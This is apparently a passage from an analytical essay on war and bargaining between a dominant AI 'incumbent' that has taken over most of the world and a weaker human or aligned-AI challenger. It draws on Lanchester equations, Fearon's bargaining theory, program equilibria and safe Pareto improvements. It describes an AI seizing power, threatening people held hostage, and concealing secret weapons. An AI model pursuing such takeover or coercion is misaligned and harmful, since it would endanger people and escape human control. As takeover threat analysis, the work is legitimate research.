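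In the model, a challenger that attacks does much worse. If an incumbent with ten units of force had to guard ten points against a challenger with one unit, it would have as much force at each point as the challenger had in total. The challenger could break through only if the incumbent had to guard more than 20 points. With 100 points, the challenger could get 0.8 of its unit through. That would be a damaging raid, but the survivors would be deep in enemy territory with most of the incumbent's forces still intact.

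Surprise is essential to such an attack. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies ran a long disinformation campaign that forced the Germans to spread their troops among many plausible landing sites. An incumbent that could see the challenger's forces gathering would know which point to reinforce.

### When machines do all the fighting

Factories would keep supplying both sides during a long war. Suppose both sides' forces grow at the same constant percentage rate, s, while suffering the losses in Lanchester's aimed-fire equations. Writing the incumbent's forces as I = e^(st)u and the challenger's as C = e^(st)v gives the original equations for u and v, so the same side wins, on the same day, as it would without production. The challenger could change the result by growing faster than the incumbent while avoiding battle. If its forces doubled every four months and the incumbent's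 every eight, it would close a tenfold gap in about 27 months. But an incumbent with more and better factories has no reason to give the challenger that time.

Factories can keep producing even when their side's army is losing, so each side would try to destroy the other's factories. A challenger with one industrial region could lose all its factories in one campaign, whereas the incumbent could lose several regions and replace the machines with ones built elsewhere.

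Machines also don't lose morale. Jia and Skaperdas mention a common belief among military experts that an army generally can't keep fighting after losing more than half its strength. Robots could fight until the last one broke. That would help a small garrison hold out longer, but it would also deny the challenger the quickest way to beat a large army, which is to make it panic.

An AI commander can direct every unit through copies of itself, while a human general can command only one army at a time. If the incumbent had the better commander, it would have that advantage on every front. If the challenger's commander was equally good, for example because it had stolen a copy of the incumbent's, the larger force would probably win more often than it has in human wars.

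Missiles reward the side with more of them even more strongly. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a formula in which the expected number of hits is

Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

where A is the number of attacking missiles, D the number of interceptors, P the chance that an interceptor stops its missile, and Q the chance that a missile hits if nothing stops it. With two interceptors per missile, a P of 0.7 and a Q of 1, 9 out of 100 missiles get through. If both sides have ten times as many, 90 get through, so growth on both sides helps the attacker.

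Now suppose the challenger has 1,000 missiles and 1,000 interceptors, and the incumbent has 10,000 of each. The incumbent can send ten interceptors after every missile, which leaves the challenger less than a 1 percent chance of a single hit. The challenger's interceptors can stop only about 700 of the incumbent's missiles, and the other 9,300 get through. These figures assume that interceptors fail independently. If the same decoy could fool all of them, sending ten after each missile would help much less.

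Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible but far from certain that very large swarms of drones would eventually favor the defender. They point out that drones can hover in one place, coordinate closely and attack several targets in turn, so a defender with enough of them might fill the airspace around a site. They wrote in 2019, when swarm attacks were speculative, and cheap attack drones have since become a standard weapon in the war in Ukraine.

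Some weapons, such as nuclear missiles, can destroy a place but not occupy it. These help the incumbent more, because it can end the challenge by wrecking one region. The challenger would have to wreck nearly everything the incumbent owned, including power and water supplies that people depend on, and would still have to rebuild afterwards.

### Distance and space

Nobody has fought a war in space, so the arguments about who would have the advantage there come mainly from physics.

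Near Earth, attack seems easier than defense. Reaching the height of a satellite 400 kilometers up takes only about a ninth of the energy needed to put the same mass into orbit there, and the satellite's own speed makes a collision destructive. A challenger that held some territory on the ground might therefore destroy many of the incumbent's satellites, even if it could not keep its own in orbit. That would weaken the incumbent's surveillance, at least until it launched replacements.

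Farther out, distance protects whatever can move. Suppose a laser fires at a spacecraft five light-minutes away. The operator sees where the craft was five minutes ago, and the beam takes another five minutes to arrive. In those ten minutes, a craft that accelerates at a thousandth of Earth's gravity in an unpredictable direction can be nearly two kilometers from its expected position. A factory on an asteroid can't dodge like that, and its waste heat makes it hard to hide, so mobile weapons would be safer than the industry that built them.

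Conquest between stars would take a lot of resources. At a tenth of the speed of light, the nearest star is about 42 years away, and a defender could spend that time building with the whole output of its sun. If an invader's rocket exhaust moves at half its cruising speed, it must launch about 7 tonnes for every tonne that reaches cruising speed, and about 55 tonnes for every tonne that arrives, because it also has to stop.

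An attacker that only wants to destroy its target doesn't have to slow down when it arrives. At a tenth of the speed of light, each kilogram of a weapon carries about as much energy as 100 kilotons of TNT. The defender could put dust in the weapon's path, and each gram would hit it with the energy of about 100 tonnes of TNT. Forethought's suggestion that the owner of a star system might keep it forever depends on whether a defender could see such a weapon in time and put enough dust in front of it, which is hard to say.

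If defenders do have the advantage in deep space, that favors whoever gets there first. A challenger that escaped to an unclaimed star system might be safe there, but one still on Earth would first have to get past the incumbent.

### Why weak states sometimes win

Weaker sides have often won wars, which is some encouragement for the challenger. Arreguín-Toft (2001) tried to explain why in *How the Weak Win Wars*. In a 2005 book with the same title, he counted 200 wars since 1800 in which one side was at least ten times as powerful as the other. The weaker side won 28.5 percent of them. Its share rose from 11.8 percent in 1800–1849 to 51.2 percent in 1950–1999.

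Arreguín-Toft measures power by multiplying population by armed forces, so a side with about three times the people and three times the soldiers counts as about ten times as powerful. A challenger's position is closer to North Vietnam's in 1965, when the United States had about ten times its population and ten times its armed forces, or about 100 times its power by this measure. The 2001 article's figures also count stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the strong side. This way of counting suits a challenger that only wants to survive, but not one that wants to remove the incumbent. North Vietnam, for example, outlasted the United States without threatening to conquer it.

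The political scientist Andrew Mack offered the best-known explanation for these upsets. In his account, only the weak side is fighting for survival, so as a war drags on, an angry public or rival leaders force the strong side to withdraw. An incumbent AI would have no voters, and it would have no rival leaders either if its copies shared its goals. It would also have more at stake than the United States had in Vietnam, since a challenger that survived might eventually replace it.

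Arreguín-Toft thinks Mack's explanation is incomplete, because strong states sometimes care intensely about distant wars. In a 2001 article, he argues that strategy matters more. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's ability to fight, and an indirect one, such as guerrilla war or terrorizing civilians, aims mainly to break its will. The strong side won 76 percent of the time when both sides used the same approach, but the weak side won 63 percent of the time when their approaches differed.

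For a challenger, the promising combination would be to fight as guerrillas while the incumbent sent its armies to find and destroy them. But guerrillas need places to hide and people willing to help them, and they depend on the enemy's restraint. In 1900, Boer commanders in South Africa chose to keep fighting as guerrillas partly because they trusted the British to behave decently. As many as 28,000 Boer women and children then died in British concentration camps. In the Caucasus, Russia spent decades fighting guerrillas who ambushed its columns from the beech forests of Chechnya. Russia eventually cut down enough of the forest to bring up heavy artillery, and resistance soon collapsed.

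An incumbent with no concern for people could go much further than Russia did. It would use the kind of strategy that Arreguín-Toft expects to work against guerrillas, and its surveillance would leave them fewer places to hide. So a challenger's chances would probably be well below the historical 28.5 percent.

Time might not help the challenger. Past wars lasted 4.9 years on average when the two sides used different approaches and 2.7 years when they used the same one. The delay helped the weaker side because the stronger side grew tired of fighting. But an incumbent whose industry doubled every eight months would be more than 100 times as large after 4.9 years.

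## Could the two sides divide control instead of fighting?

Even the winner of a war between them would lose machines, factories and time. If both sides could foresee roughly how it would end, they could agree on a division of control in advance and keep whatever the fighting would have destroyed.

### The bargaining range

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, used a simple model to ask why states so often fail to do this. Suppose the challenger would win everything with probability p and otherwise get nothing, and that war would cost the challenger c₁ and the incumbent c₂, measured as fractions of everything at stake. Fighting is then worth p − c₁ to the challenger and 1 − p − c₂ to the incumbent. If they agree that the challenger gets a share x, the incumbent keeps 1 − x, and both prefer this to war whenever

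p − c₁ < x < p + c₂

This interval is the bargaining range, and it exists whenever fighting causes losses. If the challenger has a 10 percent chance of winning and war would cause each side losses worth 5 percent of the total, giving the challenger any share between 5 and 15 percent is better for both than fighting. An incumbent that could make a single final offer would offer just over 5 percent. These figures depend on p, the challenger's chance of winning, which might be much lower for a challenger this weak, since formulas for the odds of winning disagree so widely.

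Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the model to people and AIs, and assumes that war destroys some fraction of all resources, whoever wins. If the challenger has a 10 percent chance of winning and war destroys a tenth of everything, fighting is worth 9 percent of the original resources to the challenger and 81 percent to the incumbent. Both would therefore prefer a deal that gives the challenger between 9 and 19 percent. The likely winner bears most of the loss from war, which gives a weak challenger some leverage. Even a challenger with no chance of winning could get up to 10 percent if it could destroy a tenth of everything.

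Goldstein accepts that an incumbent wouldn't bargain with a vastly weaker challenger. He thinks strategic models don't apply to AIs vastly stronger than people, just as they don't apply to a person stepping on an ant-hill, because conflict does less damage to the stronger side as the gap widens. In Fearon's formula, a weaker challenger has a lower chance of winning (p) and does less damage, so the most the incumbent would concede falls toward zero. If both numbers were one in a thousand, it would concede at most 0.2 percent of control.

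An incumbent that had spread into space could leave Earth to people and lose very little, because Earth receives only a tiny fraction of the sun's energy and the incumbent could collect the rest. Even a small war might use up more of its resources than it would give up by leaving Earth alone. Early on, when Earth's land and industry were most of what it owned, it would have to give up a far larger share. At any stage, it might refuse if it thought that people on Earth would build a stronger challenger.

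### When the sides disagree about the odds

Suppose the challenger has found a flaw that gives it a 20 percent chance of winning, while the incumbent thinks the chance is 1 percent. If fighting would do each side damage worth 5 percent of total control, the challenger will accept no less than 15 percent of control and the incumbent will offer no more than 6 percent. They can't agree if their estimates of the challenger's chance differ by more than the combined damage, which is 10 points here.

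The challenger can't easily correct the incumbent's mistake. A challenger that had found no flaw would also claim to have found one, and proving the claim would show the incumbent what to repair. Fearon describes a similar difficulty for Japan before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders underrated the Japanese forces, but Japan couldn't explain how it planned to win without making the plan less likely to work. A hidden challenger is in a worse position, because opening negotiations would end the secrecy that is its main protection. A neutral party could examine both sides and announce only the odds, but if it gave the challenger a 20 percent chance, the incumbent would know that it had missed something and start searching.

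A strong side may also gamble that the weaker one won't fight. In one of Fearon's models, one side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer without knowing how costly the other finds war. Suppose the incumbent makes the offer, the challenger's chance of winning is 10 percent, and its cost of war could equally well be anything from 0 to 10 percent of the stakes. A lower offer saves the incumbent resources but makes refusal more likely. The incumbent's best offers are:

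| Incumbent's cost of war | Share it offers | Chance that the challenger fights |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 5% | 7.5% | 25% |
| 2% | 6% | 40% |
| Almost nothing | 5% | 50% |

An incumbent that expects little damage from war therefore offers the challenger the least and takes the greatest risk of war. Talking beforehand doesn't reduce the risk in this model, since every challenger would claim to be willing to fight.

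Goldstein expects people and AIs to be especially likely to disagree about who would win a war between them. They have never fought one, nobody knows how to convert an AI's test scores into a chance of victory, and the two sides may analyze the same data differently. Two AIs might come closer to agreeing, particularly if they could simulate the war together, but the simulation would be wrong if either left out its secret weapons.

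### Promises that neither side can trust

Even if two AIs agreed about their odds of winning a fight, each would still need a reason to believe the other's promises, because nobody above them could enforce a deal. Fearon compares this problem to that of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. The threat of retaliation doesn't deter either of them, because the victim would be dead.

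A large enough advantage from striking first can eliminate every stable division. Suppose the challenger has a 20 percent chance of winning if it attacks first and a 3 percent chance if the incumbent does, and each side's losses from fighting equal 5 percent of what they are dividing. The challenger then needs at least 15 percent to prefer peace to attacking, but the incumbent, which could also attack first, will give up no more than 8 percent. Fearon thought that first-strike advantages among states had probably narrowed the range of stable divisions without eliminating it, even in 1914. The temptation to strike first might be stronger if a software attack could disable most of the other side's machines at once.

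Changes in power cause a different problem. A growing challenger may sincerely prefer a small share to war today, but once it is stronger it can demand more. The incumbent doesn't have to fear a later attack to want war now. It only has to expect a worse peace. With one change of notation, Fearon's condition for an attack now is

δp₂ − p₁ > C(1 − δ)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances of winning now and after it has grown, C is the other side's cost of war as a fraction of the total value at stake over time, and δ is how much each period counts relative to the one before. For example, if δ is 0.9, the present period contains a tenth of the total value. If C is also 0.05, an incumbent facing a challenger with a 10 percent chance of winning now will attack when it expects that chance to rise above about 12 percent.

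The threshold is so low because the rising side makes all the demands in this model, and so keeps everything the two sides save by avoiding a later war. If the incumbent made the offers instead and could give the challenger only the minimum it would accept, the incumbent would tolerate growth to about 22 percent. Either way, a challenger that was visibly catching up would give the incumbent a reason to attack.

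An incumbent whose power is growing would rather wait. Suppose the challenger's chance of winning is about to fall from 10 percent to 1 percent. After that, the challenger would expect to lose more than it gained by fighting, so the incumbent would have no reason to leave it anything, and all of the challenger's compensation would have to come now. If fighting now is worth 5 percent of the total value to the challenger, and the present period contains a tenth of the total, the incumbent would have to hand over half of the world's resources for the whole period. The challenger could use them to win, so no incumbent would agree. The challenger would do best to fight immediately, and the incumbent might make generous offers only to gain time.

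Goldstein thinks AI makes such shifts more likely, because new abilities can appear suddenly and AIs may improve themselves. He notes that rational opponents may keep adjusting a bargain to gradual shifts, but sudden ones leave no time to adjust. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the same reasoning to states, arguing that they might attack a rival before it acquires superintelligence.

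Some concessions give the side that receives them the power to demand more later. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defense of Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use them to press for more, and war followed. Chips and power plants are concessions of this kind. Goldstein adds two that are specific to AI, an off switch and the right to improve oneself.

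Stakes that the sides can't divide are the third cause of war in Fearon's account, and the one he finds least convincing. Opponents can usually add payments or draw lots, as Mafia families have done to allocate construction contracts. Compute, energy and territory are easy to divide, but an incumbent that wanted to be the world's only power for its own sake couldn't share that position. A lottery that gave the challenger a 10 percent chance of taking everything would solve this in theory, but an incumbent that lost the draw would still have its army and could ignore the result. Giving the challenger a fixed 10 percent share would require much less trust.

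### Could AIs make their promises binding?

Unlike governments, AIs may be able to show each other the program that will carry out a promise. Suppose two AIs each decide whether to keep a truce or attack. Each gets 3 points if both keep it and 2 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Attacking earns more points whatever the other does, so both attack.

Now suppose each AI submits a program that can read the other's before it acts. Both submit the same program, which keeps the truce if the other program is identical to itself and attacks otherwise. The truce holds, and neither AI gains by submitting a different program, since that would trigger an attack and leave it with a payoff of at most 2. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium.

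Requiring identical code is impractical for AIs with different designs. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, discuss a more flexible program that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two such programs cooperate if they have enough room to search for proofs, even though each one's decision depends on the other's. The researchers also tested programs with only partial information about their opponents and found that more transparency allowed more cooperation.

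Reading code has been less useful in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) recounts a 2013 tournament in which analyzing an opponent's program proved so fragile that the top finishers ignored it. Language models are better at this, and those in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) wrote programs that parsed an opponent's code and adapted to it. But these were short programs written for a game, and proving how a large neural network will behave is much harder.

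An incumbent could also show the challenger an honest program and keep a different one elsewhere. The challenger would have to inspect nearly the whole world to rule this out, while the incumbent would have to inspect only the challenger's small part of it. Being inspected would also carry a risk, because the other side could use what it saw to find weaknesses. The researchers who beat KataGo needed to see only its network's output. Even perfect inspection wouldn't settle how to divide control, since programs could enforce a 5 percent share or a 15 percent share equally well.

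Each side can check some of the other's promises without reading its code. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments such as disarmament, where the other side can detect a breach by watching what happens. This is enough when both rivals can survive a breach, but a challenger that the incumbent could destroy in one blow would learn of the breach too late.

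The two sides could instead build an AI to enforce a treaty between them. In AI 2027, a scenario by members of the AI Futures Project, American and Chinese AIs do this even though the Chinese AI is misaligned. They jointly design Consensus-1, whose first duty is to enforce their treaty, regardless of any later orders or retraining.

An enforcer has to be stronger than either side, or the incumbent could ignore it. The incumbent would therefore have to give up its armies and factories to a system it didn't control, and until it did, the challenger would be relying on its word. Each side would also have to check that the other hadn't made the enforcer secretly loyal to itself, and the incumbent would probably be better at hiding this. The United States and China are near equals in the scenario, so each has a lot to gain from the treaty, but an incumbent with 99 percent of the world's resources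 would be surrendering an almost certain victory.

Physical separation requires less trust if attacking across the border is hard. Suppose the challenger's chance of winning is 5 percent when it attacks and 15 percent when the incumbent does. With the same costs as before, any share for the challenger up to 20 percent is stable, compared with only 5 to 15 percent if it doesn't matter who attacks. Goldstein suggests giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica so that both sides have a recognizable border to respect. But missiles and satellites can reach anywhere on Earth, and an enclave would share its air and oceans with the incumbent. Separate star systems would be safer, but the incumbent would have to let the challenger leave.

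The sides could also exchange concessions in small steps. Fearon argues that bargaining over strategic territory leads to war only if even the smallest possible transfer sharply changes the odds of winning. Suppose the incumbent hands over data centers in 100 steps while the challenger dismantles its weapons. Whoever cheats at the first step gains a hundredth of the total and loses the rest. Cheating becomes more tempting toward the end, when there is little left to lose, so the two sides would need some continuing trade. Even with small steps, the incumbent could take everything back by force, which becomes easier as the challenger disarms.

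Sharing growth might deal with shifting power more directly. In European diplomacy, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, which gave the rivals less reason to attack. An incumbent could similarly give the challenger a tenth of all its new factories to keep their relative strength constant. The incumbent might accept this if refusing meant a 10 percent chance of losing everything now, but it would probably refuse if the chance were one in a thousand.

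### Threats

Being able to make binding promises can also make war more likely. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on conflict between AIs, gives the example of two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of some resource. If each can verify the other's commitment only after a delay, both may lock in their demands before learning that they are incompatible. An AI could promise to back down in that case, but its opponent would then have a reason to demand more.

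An AI might even avoid learning about its opponent's commitments. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes an AI that closes its communication channels until it is ready to commit, to show that an early demand can't influence it. The opponent might do the same. A reader of the article suggests a less extreme commitment, in which each AI destroys part of the other's gains in proportion to how far the other overreaches. In the reader's example, two AIs that each insist on 51 percent end up with 47 percent each, so they waste 6 percent of the total but still get most of what they demanded.

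An aligned challenger would be at a disadvantage in an exchange of threats, because the incumbent could threaten the people it protects. If that threat doubled the challenger's losses from war to 10 percent in the first example, the bottom of the range would fall to zero, and the challenger would rather surrender than fight.

Goldstein points out that AIs may have no civilians whom people could hold hostage in return. He mentions a remedy based on physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal that nuclear powers publish price lists for the cities they might destroy. People could announce that they would destroy a particular cluster of the AIs' computers in response to each attack on a city. This would deter an incumbent only if the challenger could reach the clusters.

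Another approach is to accept that threats will happen and try to make them harmless. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, imagine two countries that both want a desert with oil under it. If both send armies, each loses 3. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1. Both countries leave the decision to representatives whose choices they can't predict.

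The countries could agree to tell their representatives to send no armies, but to treat competing unarmed claims as if they were as bad as a war. The representatives would face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. But if both claimed the desert, each country would now get 1 instead of losing 3. Neither country has to predict the representatives' choices or agree on a fair division to see that it can't be worse off. Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a change a safe Pareto improvement.

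AIs could use the same idea to replace a war with a simulated war or a lottery. In one example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, one AI demands 50 percent of the influence over a successor, and the other demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Each AI adds a clause saying that if their demands clash and the other AI has a matching clause, they will fight without the device.

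*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, each side prefers to include a clause of this kind and can then secure at least the worst payoff it would get from any efficient agreement. The assumptions are demanding, since the two sides must be able to read each other's programs exactly and must believe that offering to renegotiate won't lead the other to bargain harder. The guarantee may also be of little use to a challenger, because an agreement that gives the incumbent everything is efficient too. The guarantee would protect the challenger from an outcome worse than surrender, but would not ensure it a share of control.

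The challenger could also redirect threats away from people by training its successor to have a surrogate goal, such as caring slightly more about a set of empty servers than about a city. The incumbent would then do better to threaten the servers, and nobody would die if it carried out the threat. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in 2016, and Tobias Baumann published the first post about them a year later.

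This works only if the incumbent believes that the challenger would give in to protect the servers as readily as to protect the city. The challenger also mustn't raise its demands because losing would do less harm, or the incumbent would have no reason to cooperate. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks an AI may have to adopt a surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments. It also warns that a sensible safety rule, forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval, could prevent it from adopting one if a war killed everyone who could approve.

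Later work has found more situations where such improvements exist. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) let the players play a substitute game and pay each other according to its result. In one example, each player loses 2 in a clash instead of 9. In randomly generated games, adding payments made improvements larger and more common, but also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which one to use. If an incumbent would lose almost nothing in a war, making the war less destructive barely benefits it.

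### What would a small share be worth?

Even one percent of the sun's output is far more energy than Earth receives. That share could give people nearly everything they want if their values saturate, meaning that extra resources eventually add little value. Health, safety and comfort for everyone alive would take a tiny part of it. But someone who thinks that a universe with twice as many happy lives is twice as good would always have a use for more, and would see settling for one percent as a 99 percent loss.

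Suppose, for illustration, that values which saturate do so at 1 percent of all resources, and that their fulfillment rises steadily up to that point. The table compares a guaranteed share with a 10 percent chance of winning everything, leaving aside the costs of war:

| What people value | Worth of a 1% share | Smallest share as good as a 10% chance of everything |
|---|---|---|
| All of it grows with resources | 1% | 10% |
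| Half grows, half saturates | 50.5% | 0.2% |
| All of it saturates | 100% | 0.1% |

People with even partly saturating values should therefore settle for a share that would be a terrible deal for people whose values don't saturate. Fearon argues more generally that sides that dislike gambling prefer some agreements to war even if war costs nothing. Saturating values also make people easy to exploit, because an incumbent that knew about the second row of the table might offer 0.3 percent.

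The incumbent's values matter just as much. If it could do everything it wanted with half the world's resources, it would lose nothing by giving up the other half, and it should concede a lot to avoid even a small risk of defeat. But an AI like that would have had less reason to seize most of the world. If it always wanted more resources, it would count every percentage point it gave up as a loss. The two sides might still gain by taking different things instead of equal shares of everything. People could keep Earth, which they value for much more than its energy, and the incumbent could take more of space.

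The value of a share also depends on the conditions attached to it. To keep the balance of power from shifting, the incumbent would probably insist on limits to the challenger's research, computing and access to space, and on inspections to enforce them. People in the challenger's territory could live in health and comfort under those rules for a very long time, but they would have no way to respond if the incumbent changed its mind. People in the incumbent's territory would get nothing unless the challenger bargained for them too, perhaps by giving up some of its own share in return for their right to leave.
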